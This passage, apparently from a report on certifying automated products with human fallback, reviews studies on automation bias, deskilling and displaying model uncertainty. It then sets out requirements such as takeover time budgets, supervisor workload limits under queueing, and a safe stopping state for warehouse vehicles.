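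The senator's report also criticises transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds according to company figures. When a stopped vehicle needs advice, these delays matter much less than the quality of the answer and the length of the queue. They would matter if a person were steering the vehicle remotely.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

People who work with a usually reliable product tend to accept its suggestions without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent.

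Having people make their own judgement before they see the model's output can reduce automation bias. In PRAIM, radiologists did this before they saw an alert, so it could not influence their first reading. The "normal" tags, however, were visible from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that these tags may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. Some of this difference is reasonable, because tagged examinations are easier, but a radiologist who barely looks at them is unlikely to catch a wrong tag.

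A person can also lose the skill that the fallback requires. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. When they worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. But the concern applies to any product that handles routine cases and leaves people only rare, difficult ones.

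### Does showing uncertainty help?

Manufacturers often propose showing users the uncertainty estimate, assuming that users will then know when to intervene. The evidence for this is mixed. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) reports a test in a driving simulator with snow on the road. Drivers who could see the uncertainty estimate took over faster when necessary, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. The display is therefore worth having only if it is accurate. If it shows low uncertainty when the system is wrong, these drivers are less likely to notice the danger themselves.

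In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with a model's help. Showing people the model's confidence made them rely on the model more when its confidence was high, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Knowing that a model's confidence is low is of little use to a person who has no information beyond what the model has.

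For rejected predictions, the wording of the handover also matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) had people judge wildlife photographs that a model had deferred to them. People did significantly better when the researchers told them that the model had deferred but hid its prediction. This suggests that the warehouse supervisor should see the picture and the message "the vehicle could not classify this", without the vehicle's guess. But the study used photographs of animals, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the test with its own users.

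### What a certifier can require

The manufacturer should state a time budget that runs from the takeover request to stable control or a correct decision, and show that nearly all users can meet it. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of users can meet it, the manufacturer must test 299 randomly chosen users with no failures. The users should be busy with something else when the request comes, as they would be in practice.

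Remote supervisors need a workload limit. Suppose 100 warehouse vehicles each send a request every four hours, and each request takes a supervisor 2 minutes on average. One supervisor is then busy 83 percent of the time, and in a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying task lengths, the average wait is 10 minutes. A second supervisor reduces it to about 25 seconds. But if smoke stops 40 vehicles at once, two supervisors still need 40 minutes to release them all. The manufacturer should set the workload limit for such surges, and the system should stop sending vehicles into the affected hall as soon as the queue grows too long.

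The certifier should ask for a test of the display with real users on rejected cases, including some where the product's suggestion is wrong. The results should show how often users decide correctly with and without the display, and how often the component would have been right by itself. The supervisor's answer should not be enough to restart a vehicle while its laser scanner still detects something in the way. To keep supervisors in practice, the manufacturer can mix cases with known answers into their normal work and track their error rate.

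Finally, the product needs a safe state that it enters if nobody responds. The certifier can test this by triggering 40 requests at once, leaving them all unanswered and checking where the vehicles stop. If any vehicle blocks a fire exit, the fallback fails the test, even if supervisors normally respond quickly.
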